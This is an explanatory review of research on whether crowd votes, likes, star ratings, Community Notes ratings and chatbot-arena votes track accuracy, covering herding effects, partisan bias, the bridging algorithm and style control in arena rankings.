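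Balancing crowds by party made little difference to accuracy. Allen's balanced crowds of 26 did about as well as crowds of 26 Democrats, and Godel's balanced crowds, like the randomly chosen ones, stayed below 63%. Balance also protects the result from the charge that one party decided it. Allen and colleagues caution that this works in the United States because the two parties are about the same size, and that elsewhere a majority might certify falsehoods about a minority.

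Left and right may also be the wrong groups to balance, or not the only ones. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 213 million ratings from Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate corrections to posts. They found that raters divide along a second line, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Those ratings measure helpfulness rather than accuracy, but if accuracy judgments divide in the same way, a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still lean heavily for or against official sources.

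Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) review this research in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and are optimistic about crowds, though several of them also worked on the 2021 experiment. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) accept in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that small balanced crowds can approach professional accuracy, but warn that crowds on real platforms may not. Researchers recruited the raters and selected the articles in the experiments, whereas volunteers on a platform can choose what to rate, pay little attention, or vote down a correction because it embarrasses their side.

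### What people would share

In the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, the other half of the participants saw the same 36 headlines but said whether they would consider sharing them online. For this half, unlike the first, party mattered more than truth. Willingness to share rose by only 5.9 points when a headline was true, but by 19.3 points when it suited the participant's party.

One false headline said that police had arrested over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 15.7% of Republicans judged it accurate, but 51.1% said they would consider sharing it. A majority vote among these Republicans would have rejected the headline if the question was about accuracy, but narrowly approved it if the question was about sharing.

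People might share a false story because they believe it, because they care more about something else than accuracy, or because they never stop to think about whether it is true. To estimate how much each reason contributes, the researchers asked 710 people whether they would share various headlines, and had some of them judge each headline's accuracy just before. They attribute 51% of the willingness to share false headlines to inattention, 33% to mistaken belief and 16% to caring more about something else. In two other experiments, rating the accuracy of one unrelated headline at the start at least doubled the gap between participants' willingness to share true stories and false ones.

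The split between the two questions also appears outside party politics. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) found in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* that people were far worse at telling true claims about the virus from false ones when deciding what to share than when judging accuracy.

People sometimes share a story to mock it or to ask whether it is true, so sharing is not quite the same as approval. The participants were also only describing what they might share. But Pennycook and colleagues cite a large Twitter study in which political alignment predicted actual sharing much better than accuracy did. The caravan headline suggests that a crowd can recognise a falsehood and still promote it, which matters to anyone who collects votes, including companies that ask annotators which AI answer is better.

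## Votes, likes and stars on websites compared with accuracy

Most participants in those experiments judged without seeing anyone else's answers. On a website, people usually see an item's score before they vote on it, and the score often determines whether they see the item at all. One vote can therefore lead to others, regardless of the item's quality.

### Votes that cause votes

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested whether early votes influence later ones in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), using a news site where users vote on each other's comments. They took about 101,000 new comments and randomly gave some an upvote, some a downvote and most neither. The first person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched one. The planted downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other users added enough upvotes to cancel them out.

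*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) describes a similar experiment on Reddit. Every two minutes for several months, a program found the newest post and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, with equal probability. Four days later the researchers recorded the post's score, leaving out their own vote. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) adds a parallel experiment on Reddit comments.

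| Where the votes were planted | Effect of one upvote on the average final score | Effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a news site (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor) | +25% | No net effect |
| 93,019 Reddit posts (Glenski and colleagues) | +11% | −5% |
| 96,486 Reddit comments (Glenski and Weninger) | No significant change | −37% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how each site orders posts and comments. Reddit ranks posts by score, so an upvote puts a post in front of more people, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. Glenski and Weninger think this accounts for most of the effect on posts. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a busy thread one downvote may hide a comment. The news site listed comments by date, so a planted upvote couldn't move a comment up the page, and users there must have been reacting to the score itself.

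The Reddit averages depend heavily on a few hits. The median post finished with a score of 2. A planted upvote didn't change that median, but it made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of at least 2,000. A planted downvote lowered the median to 1 without reducing a post's chance of becoming a hit.

None of these experiments checked whether the posts or comments were accurate. But the planted votes were random, so neither they nor the votes they attracted carried any information about accuracy. Real early votes are not random, and if the first readers of a post share a mistake, herding adds to the correlated error that a larger crowd can't average away.

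### Position, length and acceptance on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. The largest, Stack Overflow, is for programmers. Users vote answers up or down, and the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted. Higher-scoring answers appear nearer the top of the page.

Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, analysed about 23 million votes from 250 of these communities. They estimated which characteristics predicted a voter's choice among the answers available at that moment. The two strongest predictors were an answer's position on the page and its share of all the words in the answers. The writer's reputation, the readability of the text and the number of links mattered little.

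Position and share of words became stronger predictors as the number of answers rose from two to 20. People may read less carefully when there is more to read, or those who vote late, when a question already has many answers, may be less careful to begin with. Once the model included an answer's share of words, its word count had a slightly negative association with votes. This suggests that voters favored answers that were longer than the others on the page, rather than long answers in general.

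These results don't prove that voters ignored quality. The top answer may be there because earlier voters correctly judged it the best, and the longest answer may be the most complete. Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations. Their evidence on acceptance is stronger. Voters favoured the answer that the asker would eventually accept, but they favoured it more strongly after the asker had accepted it, especially when there were many alternatives. Acceptance shows voters that someone else approved of the answer but doesn't improve it, much like the random "most popular" label in the dot-counting experiment.

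Askers relied on an answer's position and share of words even more than voters did, and acceptance correlated only weakly with an answer's score, at 0.1 to 0.2. Researchers who use acceptance to measure correctness are therefore comparing one kind of approval with another.

### Insecure code on Stack Overflow

Code that handles passwords, encryption and secure connections can be checked against published security standards. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this for Java code on Stack Overflow in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* They selected security-related code that appeared in similar form more than once and labelled it secure or insecure by hand. For example, they labelled code insecure if it accepted any certificate a server presented, because an attacker could then impersonate the server.

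Of the 1,429 answers that contained such code, 644 (45%) were insecure. Askers had accepted 536 of the answers, and 239 of these (also 45%) were insecure, so choosing an accepted answer gave a programmer no better chance of getting secure code.

Insecure answers averaged a score of 14, compared with 5 for secure ones. But a test that compares the ranks of the two groups, and so gives little weight to extreme scores, showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.97). The higher average therefore comes from a small number of very popular insecure answers. The votes didn't favour secure code, but these figures don't show that voters generally preferred insecure code.

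Insecure answers had also had more opportunity to collect votes, because they were slightly older on average and their pages had about twice as many views. According to Fischer and colleagues, some of these answers recommended methods whose weaknesses researchers exposed only later.

Many voters were probably judging whether the code worked. A programmer whose app fails to connect to a server can remove the error by switching off the certificate check. The largest group of similar insecure snippets did something like this in 32 places, and askers accepted 13 of those answers. In 25 of the 32, neither the answer nor the comments mentioned the danger. An upvote on such an answer may correctly indicate that the code fixed the error, but readers can't infer from it that the code is safe.

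An earlier study, *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017), found a smaller gap in average scores. It used a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples to sort Android-related code as secure or insecure. Secure answers had an average score of 4.8 and insecure ones 4.4. Insecure answers averaged 15.5 if someone had posted a security warning under them and 6.2 if no one had.

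Popularity is more likely to lead to warnings than the other way around, because popular answers have more readers, some of whom notice the problem and comment on it. The answers with warnings averaged about 16,500 views, compared with 10,000 for those without. Each person who writes a warning can also cast only one downvote, which barely affects an already high score.

### Likes on health videos

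Medical researchers have published many studies that compare likes with the quality of health videos. They typically search a platform for the name of a condition, score the top results and calculate the correlation between the scores and the number of likes.

Some studies score accuracy itself. *Perception, Quality, and Accuracy of Sunscreen Content on TikTok* (Roland-McGowan, Diehl and colleagues, 2025) checked the 100 most-liked English-language videos from a search for "sunscreen" against dermatologists' guidelines. *Quality, reliability, and stigmatizing content of sexual and gender minority health videos* (Hu, Yu and Yang, 2026) rated 194 videos on the Chinese platforms Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Bilibili. It scored medical accuracy from 0 to 5, separately from overall quality.

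Other studies use general quality scales. In *Evaluating the quality of educational TikTok videos on diabetic retinopathy*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied Chinese videos about an eye disease caused by diabetes. They used DISCERN, a set of 16 questions about the reliability of health information and how well it covers treatment. In *The quality and reliability evaluation of Parkinson's disease-related short videos*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a five-question version of DISCERN.

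| Topic | Videos | What reviewers scored | Correlation with likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunscreen (Roland-McGowan and colleagues) | 100 | Accuracy | −0.23 |
| Sexual and gender minority health (Hu and colleagues) | 194 | Accuracy | 0.08 |
| Sexual and gender minority health (Hu and colleagues) | 194 | Overall quality | 0.10 |
| Parkinson's disease (Feng and colleagues) | 166 | Five-question DISCERN | 0.44 |
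| Diabetic retinopathy (Jiang and colleagues) | 200 | Full DISCERN | 0.76 |

Results on other conditions also vary. *Stratified and combined analysis of the quality of lumbar spinal stenosis–related videos* found correlations of only 0.06 to 0.10 between likes and three quality scores, while *The quality and reliability of short videos about depression on TikTok (Douyin)* found 0.25 to 0.36. No meta-analysis appears to combine the correlations between likes and accuracy. Averaging the figures above would be a poor substitute, because the studies measured different things and few of them adjusted for other causes of likes.

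The negative correlation in the sunscreen study covers all 100 videos and mainly reflects the popularity of opinion over factual content, rather than a preference for false videos. Only six videos were inaccurate, while 35 were accurate, two were mixed and 57 expressed opinions that the researchers didn't classify as true or false. The accurate videos averaged about 136,000 likes and the inaccurate ones about 119,000. The other 59 videos, nearly all of them opinion, averaged about 293,000.

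Even that comparison is weak evidence of what viewers preferred, because people can't like a video they never see. Dividing total likes by total views gives 5.0 likes per 100 views for the accurate videos, 5.6 for the inaccurate ones and 5.5 for the rest. Viewers liked all three groups at about the same rate, and most of the difference in likes came from how many people saw each video. The platform's recommendations and the size of the uploader's following both affect view counts.

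Older videos have also had longer to collect likes. *Evaluating TikTok and YouTube as patient-education resources on kidney transplantation* allowed for this by calculating likes per day. The correlations with two quality scores were still close to zero, between −0.09 and 0.14.

The correlation for Parkinson's disease shows how a difference between platforms can look like good judgment by viewers. The typical Douyin video had 1,019 likes and a DISCERN score of 3 out of 5, while the typical Bilibili video had 46 likes and a score of 2. Neurologists had uploaded 77% of the Douyin videos and 19% of the Bilibili ones. Combining the platforms produced the correlation of 0.44, but likes and DISCERN scores were not significantly correlated within either platform.

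Who uploaded the videos may also explain much of the 0.76 for diabetic retinopathy. The ten videos from non-profit organisations, which included hospitals and news agencies, had a median of 18,000 likes and an average DISCERN score of 59. The 174 videos from medical professionals had medians of about 305 likes and 48 points, and the eight from companies averaged 17 likes and about 23 points. Viewers may have rewarded the better information, but a large hospital or news agency can also have a big audience and a professional production team. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare good and bad videos from similar uploaders with similar numbers of views.

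Confounding can hide a relationship as well as create one. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and content evaluation of anal fistula information on TikTok and Bilibili*, found that likes were generally unrelated to quality. Specialist doctors' videos had more likes and better scores than other people's, but Douyin videos had far more likes than Bilibili videos while covering fewer aspects of the disease. These two differences push the overall correlation between likes and completeness in opposite directions.

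#### Quality scores and accuracy

A high quality score doesn't mean a video is accurate. DISCERN gives higher scores for clear aims, balance and a discussion of treatment options. The Global Quality Score, another common scale, rates how useful and well organised a video is. The JAMA benchmarks check whether a video identifies its author, sources, date and conflicts of interest. A video that gives the wrong dose can still do well on these measures, and a correct ten-second tip may score badly because it leaves so much out. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the scales they used can't directly identify false statements.

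Hu and colleagues scored both and found a correlation of 0.38 between overall quality and accuracy. Suppose that the same were true of the diabetic retinopathy videos, where likes and quality correlated at 0.76. If two quantities have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other must lie between

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \quad \text{and} \quad ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

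With a = 0.76 and b = 0.38, the correlation between likes and accuracy could be anywhere from −0.31 to 0.89. Even a strong correlation between likes and a quality score therefore doesn't show whether people liked the accurate videos more.

The choice of scale can change the result for the same videos. In *Quality and reliability assessment of systemic lupus erythematosus related health information*, likes had a correlation of −0.23 with DISCERN but 0.02 with the Global Quality Score. *Assessing the accuracy and educational value of YouTube videos*, on an anaesthetic technique, reports correlations of 0.69 with DISCERN and 0.00 with the JAMA benchmarks. That study had only 36 videos, so sampling error alone gives the 0.69 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.83.

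Kang (2025), in *The quality of evidence of and engagement with video medical claims*, graded the scientific evidence for claims in 309 videos and found very low or no evidence for those in 62.5% of the videos. According to HealthDay's *Most doctor made YouTube health videos lack strong proof study finds* (2026), health professionals made all the videos, which were about cancer and diabetes, and those with weaker evidence often had more viewers. But views measure exposure rather than approval, and a claim with little evidence may still be true.

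Of these studies, Hu and colleagues' comes closest to directly comparing likes with accuracy across a range of good and bad videos. It found a correlation of 0.08, which suggests that likes are of little use for picking out accurate videos in search results. The study doesn't show how viewers would have voted if every video had reached the same audience.

### Product stars and laboratory tests

Star ratings have the advantage of usually coming from buyers who have tried the product. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, in *Navigating by the Stars* (2016), compared Amazon's average ratings for 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. They chose categories in which products differ in quality, not just style.

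The average correlation between stars and test scores was 0.18. When two products in a category had different ratings, the one with more stars had the better test score 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Many of the average ratings were based on too few ratings to be precise. Expensive products and premium brands also had more stars than other products with the same test scores, which may reflect a shared bias towards high prices and famous names.

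Consumer Reports chooses how much weight to give each aspect of performance, and buyers may reasonably disagree with its choices. The researchers therefore also looked at resale prices, which should be higher for products that hold up well. Stars didn't predict these either. Shoppers still relied more on the average rating than on price or the number of ratings when they judged quality, and they put too much trust in averages based on few ratings.

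The *Journal of Consumer Research* published three replies alongside the article. Itamar Simonson questioned whether objective performance matters to consumers as much as the researchers assumed. Russell Winer and Peter Fader argued that the low correlations were neither surprising nor important. Robert Kozinets pointed out that average stars capture only a small part of what people communicate in reviews. De Langhe and colleagues agreed with Kozinets about the narrow scope, rejected Winer and Fader's criticisms and maintained that performance matters to consumers.

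Simonson's objection is stronger for some products than for others. Buyers of headphones may care more about whether other people enjoyed them than about laboratory measurements. Parents choosing a car seat want to know how it performs in a crash, but hardly any reviewers will have used it in one. Reviewers can report that the straps are easy to fasten and the fabric washes well, and a seat can earn five stars for those qualities without protecting a child any better.

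## Community Notes and approval across political sides

Likes, upvotes and stars usually count the same whoever gives them, so a large group with a shared opinion can push an item to the top without anyone else's support. X (formerly Twitter) tries to prevent this in Community Notes, its system for correcting misleading posts. Users write short notes on posts, other users rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Researchers use the term "bridging" for ranking items by this kind of approval instead of by total approval.

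Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. By June 2026, contributors had written about 2.75 million notes, and 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one, according to updated figures in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). Meta, TikTok and YouTube have launched similar features. X publishes the ratings and the code, so researchers can rerun the algorithm and test changes to it.

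A simple vote on the notes would partly measure party loyalty. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied contributors to Birdwatch in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022). As Chuai and colleagues summarise the results, contributors tended to write notes on posts by people from the other party, and were more likely to rate a note unhelpful if someone from the other party had written it. Contributors may choose those posts because they notice their opponents' mistakes more quickly. The difference in ratings is harder to justify, because if two groups rate the same notes differently, at least one group is misjudging accuracy or judging by something else.

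### The rating equation

Raters choose between helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 and 0. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

| Term | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| μ, the global mean | How readily people rate notes helpful in general |
| i_u, the rater intercept | How lenient or harsh this rater is, whatever the note |
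| i_n, the note intercept | How helpful people find this note once the other terms have accounted for their share |
| f_u f_n, the product of viewpoint factors | Approval or disapproval that comes from the rater and the note being on the same side or on opposite sides |

The algorithm estimates every term from the ratings alone, without data on which party raters support. It fits the values so that its predictions are close to the actual ratings, and people who rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoint factors. In practice, these factors largely follow the divide between left and right.

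The algorithm also penalises large values, because most people rate a tiny share of the notes and a few ratings could otherwise produce extreme estimates. Chuai and colleagues explain that the penalty is five times as heavy on the intercepts as on the viewpoint factors. The algorithm therefore attributes approval to viewpoint where possible and raises the note intercept only for the rest. X displays a note if this intercept is at least 0.40, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The live system also runs further checks and several variants of the model.

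To see how a less popular note can win, suppose 100 people rate two notes as helpful or not helpful. Eighty have a viewpoint factor of −1 and twenty have a factor of +1. No one is unusually lenient, and the global mean is 0.3.

| | Approvals from the 80 | Approvals from the 20 | Total approvals | Viewpoint factor of the note | Note intercept | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 | 0 | 80 | −0.5 | 0.20 | No |
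| Note B | 60 | 15 | 75 | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

Note A's average rating is 1 in the large group and 0 in the small one. The equation matches both averages with an intercept of 0.2 and a viewpoint factor of −0.5, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Note B averages 0.75 in both groups, so its viewpoint factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. If we ignore the penalties, the intercept in this example is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, minus the global mean, so the 20 people in the small group have as much influence on it as the 80 in the large one.

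### What approval from both sides measures

The question that raters answer is whether a note is helpful, not whether it is true. The simple model of approval from earlier shows what bridging can and can't correct. With a partisan term added, the approval of rater u for note n is

$$A_{un} = w\,t_n + a\,g_n + f_u f_n + e_{un}$$

where t is truth, g is agreeableness and e is noise. If the algorithm estimates the partisan term correctly, it can subtract it, and averaging over many raters removes the noise. What remains is w t + a g, so the note intercept still includes anything that pleases both sides, such as a neutral tone or a mistaken belief that they share. A note claiming that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis could do well, because the belief has nothing to do with party.

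Contributors may also have more in common than their politics suggest. *Trust the crowd* cites research showing that people who fact-check on X are disproportionately heavy users who follow partisan outlets on several sides. Bridging doesn't remove any errors that come from a bias these users share.

Sources are one way that helpfulness and truth are connected. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study in which the odds of a helpful rating were 2.33 times higher when a note linked to an outside source. Links to highly biased sources on either side made a note less likely to be rated helpful. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, report that about 12% of notes citing a professional fact-check get published, compared with 8.3% of notes overall. Readers can check a linked source, so rewarding links should help accurate notes. But a reputable source may not support what the note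 claims, and a rater in a hurry might not open the link.

### Checks of accuracy

In 2024, Matthew Allen and colleagues published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* of notes about COVID-19 vaccines. They found 657 such notes among 45,783 from a single year. The reviewers, who included an infectious disease doctor and a virologist, examined a random sample of 205, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They agreed on accuracy for 96% of the notes before resolving their differences. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 97.5% of the notes were entirely accurate, 2% were partially accurate and 0.5% were inaccurate. Nearly half cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% cited weak ones, such as blogs.

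This is strong evidence that the notes on this topic were reliable, but not that bridging made them so. To show that, researchers would have to compare the notes that passed the test with those that failed it. The notes also often addressed claims that are easy to correct accurately. In *X's Community Notes Are a Model for Public Health Success*, Allen and Ayers attribute the accuracy partly to a focus on clear falsehoods, such as the claim that vaccines contain 5G chips for mind control.

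*Fact-check?* (2026) covers a wider range of posts and separates the work of writers from that of raters. It uses 19,042 posts that users asked Grok, X's AI chatbot, to check, and treats Grok's verdict as ground truth.

| | Posts that Grok judged inaccurate | Posts that Grok judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote a note flagging the post | 25.4% | 10.0% |
| X displayed a note, if someone had written one | 27.5% | 15.5% |
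| X displayed a note, out of all posts | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| Ratings of the notes that were "helpful" | 54.7% | 47.8% |

Writers flagged inaccurate posts 2.5 times as often as accurate ones. The rating stage then favoured notes on inaccurate posts by a further factor of 1.8. Rating therefore added information about accuracy, but writers added more by choosing which posts to flag. The difference in raw approval was only seven percentage points.

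Grok can be wrong, so some notes disputing "accurate" posts may have been correct. Also, 37.4% of the displayed notes on these posts dealt with framing, context, outdated information or side details without disputing the main claim, so they could be correct even if that claim was true.

### Accurate notes that never appear

Most notes never reach the public. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the system had rated 9.4% of notes helpful, while 87.1% had the status "needs more ratings". Some of these notes are poor, and others attract too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.8% of Greek notes and 10.9% of all notes, but the gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for the number of ratings.

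Notes on controversial topics are also less likely to be published. The same researchers found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams, 9.0% of those about COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% of those about elections and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. People on both sides dislike being defrauded, so a note exposing a fake giveaway wins agreement more easily than an equally accurate note about a disputed ballot count. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation failed to gain enough agreement for publication. Failure to be published is therefore poor evidence that a note is inaccurate.

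Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear. After a note was displayed, raters with views similar to its author's rated it more favourably, and those with opposing views rated it more negatively. The opposing raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. But when the researchers reran the algorithm without this group's post-display ratings, scores rose more for the notes that had disappeared than for those that had stayed up.

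Chuai and colleagues think the opposing raters were more likely acting on partisanship than catching real faults that friendly raters had missed, because the opposing raters also became more negative towards notes that cited high-quality websites. The researchers didn't check whether the vanished notes were accurate, so the 30.2% measures instability rather than an error rate.

### Pressure to match the final verdict

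In September 2022, the platform began scoring raters as well as notes. A rater's score, called Rating Impact, goes up when their rating matches the final verdict on a note and down when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. The rule is meant to reward good judgment, but it also gives people a reason to predict the verdict instead of reporting what they think.

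Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the incentive with a simple model. If a rater privately thinks a note deserves s and expects the platform's verdict to be m, the rating they give is

$$a = \rho s + (1-\rho)m$$

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on their own opinion. Someone with s = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5 would report 0.55. If a thousand people have the same opinion and the same expectation, their average is also 0.55, so recruiting more of them doesn't recover the 0.2. The researchers assume that ρ is lower for controversial notes, which are the ones where independent opinions would be most useful.

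Ratings from before and after the change fit this account. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who stayed there moved closer to the middle. In a fixed group of 1,202 users, the correlation between people's ratings and how well the notes matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Other explanations are possible. Twitter also expanded access to the programme from October 2022 and relaxed its definition of a helpful note at around the same time. Newcomers cannot have directly caused the fall in correlation, because the group of raters was fixed, but people whose ratings depend less on viewpoint might be judging the notes more fairly. A third result is harder to explain as greater fairness. Over the following 12 weeks, the share of minority raters' activity that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative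 to everyone else's, as would be expected if they were protecting their scores.

Researchers have proposed ways to give some raters more influence without rewarding agreement with the majority. Alimohammadi and colleagues weight people by how consistent their ratings are after adjusting for viewpoint and leniency. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) make the same adjustment, but give more weight to people whose ratings follow the estimated quality of the notes. On heavily rated notes, their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the current algorithm to get equally close to the score a note receives from many ratings. Goyal and colleagues say there is no ground truth for note quality, so a method can reach the crowd's verdict with fewer ratings without making that verdict any more truthful.

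### Trust in institutions as a second divide

Bridging works only for disagreements that the viewpoint factor can represent, and X uses a single factor. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division among raters and interpret it as a difference in trust in institutions. A note that quotes a public health agency might satisfy people in both parties who trust the agency, but not those who don't.

The researchers sorted notes that barely divided raters politically and had at least 100 ratings into five equal groups by their distance from the middle of the second line. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the nearest group and 11.7% of those in the furthest.

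Adding a second factor to the algorithm wouldn't be enough to get the unpublished notes published. When Andreou and Sirivianos added one, the notes still had low intercepts, and some of them may be less helpful. X would also have to change what it counts as agreement. It could publish notes that bridge either divide, which would allow more notes, or require agreement across both, which would be stricter than the current rule. The researchers had no direct measure of raters' trust in institutions, and part of the second divide may reflect region or language. They also didn't test whether the rejected notes were true, and notes that defend official claims can end up far from the middle, as can notes that attack them.

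### The most active raters

A small share of contributors do most of the rating. The busiest 1% gave 23.1% of all ratings in the data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, and the busiest 10% gave 61.5%. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that the busiest tenth of raters were more politically polarized than the rest. They inferred each rater's leaning from whose posts their ratings tended to defend or criticize.

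Nudo and colleagues then reran the algorithm without the busiest raters. Removing just ten people, out of about 1.3 million, caused 4,587 of the 152,565 helpful notes (3%) to lose that status. Another 7,768 notes were no longer rated unhelpful.

The result doesn't show that these raters distort the system. They may supply many of the ratings that good notes need to be published, in which case losing them would make the system worse. In the simulation, old notes could also change status, whereas X normally fixes a note's status after two weeks, so the live system may be more stable.

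### Notes written by AI

X now lets AI systems propose notes, which it labels as AI-written and submits to the same raters as human-written notes. Eight AI bots wrote half of all notes, according to a May 2026 report by Alexios Mantzarlis cited in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker field-tested their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

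Raters scored the AI's notes higher than human notes, by about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1 among politically neutral and left-leaning raters and by about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Yet X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so AI notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The algorithm's penalty pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

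To make the comparison fairer, the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored higher, but only slightly (0.21 versus 0.18). When the same person had rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the person rated the AI note higher in 54% of the rest.

Raters could also give reasons for their ratings. The table shows how often they chose each reason, averaged over posts with both kinds of note. "Somewhat helpful" ratings count as both positive and critical, because X lets raters give either kind of reason for them.

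| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources (positive ratings) | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language (positive ratings) | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased (critical ratings) | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect (critical ratings) | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed (critical ratings) | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The AI notes did better on sources and tone. The difference in how often raters chose "incorrect", the only reason here that directly concerns truth, was not statistically significant. Raters complained more often that an AI note was unnecessary, in many cases because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

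Li and Bakker designed the AI writer to appeal across party lines, for instance by asking it to look for sources from across the political spectrum. Its notes were also a third longer than human ones, and longer text may itself attract votes, as on Stack Exchange. The higher ratings therefore show that an AI can write notes that people with different politics find helpful, but not that its notes are more accurate. Training an AI on bridging scores would reward neutral wording and respectable links along with truth.

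The notes' sources provide some indirect evidence on accuracy. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, gave the AI's sources an average of 3.5 out of 5 for factual reporting and the human writers' sources 3.2. But it had ratings for only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human writers' links, and a note can misreport a reliable source. Li and Bakker didn't have experts check the notes themselves. In a direct test, fact-checkers would check both sets of notes without knowing which came from the AI.

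## Public votes between chatbot answers

People also vote directly on AI answers, on websites called arenas. The largest, Arena, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor asks any question and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. After the visitor votes for one or declares a tie, the site reveals which models wrote them. Votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

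The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking, giving each AI model one score based on all its contests. On the scale arenas normally use, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs". Voters write the questions themselves, so they know best what they wanted. But people often ask questions because they don't know the answer, and they can vote without checking the facts.

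Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes limits on repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes, and filters to catch users who try to make a model reveal its name or who vote in statistically odd ways. These measures make cheating harder, but they can't remove a bias that voters share.

### Style control

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The group suspected that voters were responding to length and to formatting such as headers and lists. It therefore added these features to the Bradley-Terry model, an adjustment called style control:

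$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f d_f)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores, $d_f$ is the difference between the answers on feature f (for example, how much more bold text A's answer has), and $\gamma_f$ is the estimated weight of that feature. Suppose A wins 55% of its contests with B and always uses more bold text. The plain formula gives A a lead of about 35 points. If the estimate from all the votes is that this much extra bold text is worth 35 points, style control gives the two models equal scores.

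The ranking changed when LMSYS made the adjustment. A larger study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed 137,293 French-language votes that chose a winner, covering 116 models. The votes came from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Its voters are unpaid volunteers who don't need an account, and many of them are in schools and universities (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). The study measured only the text that was visible when the person voted.

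The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rose when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, after controlling for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Considered alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
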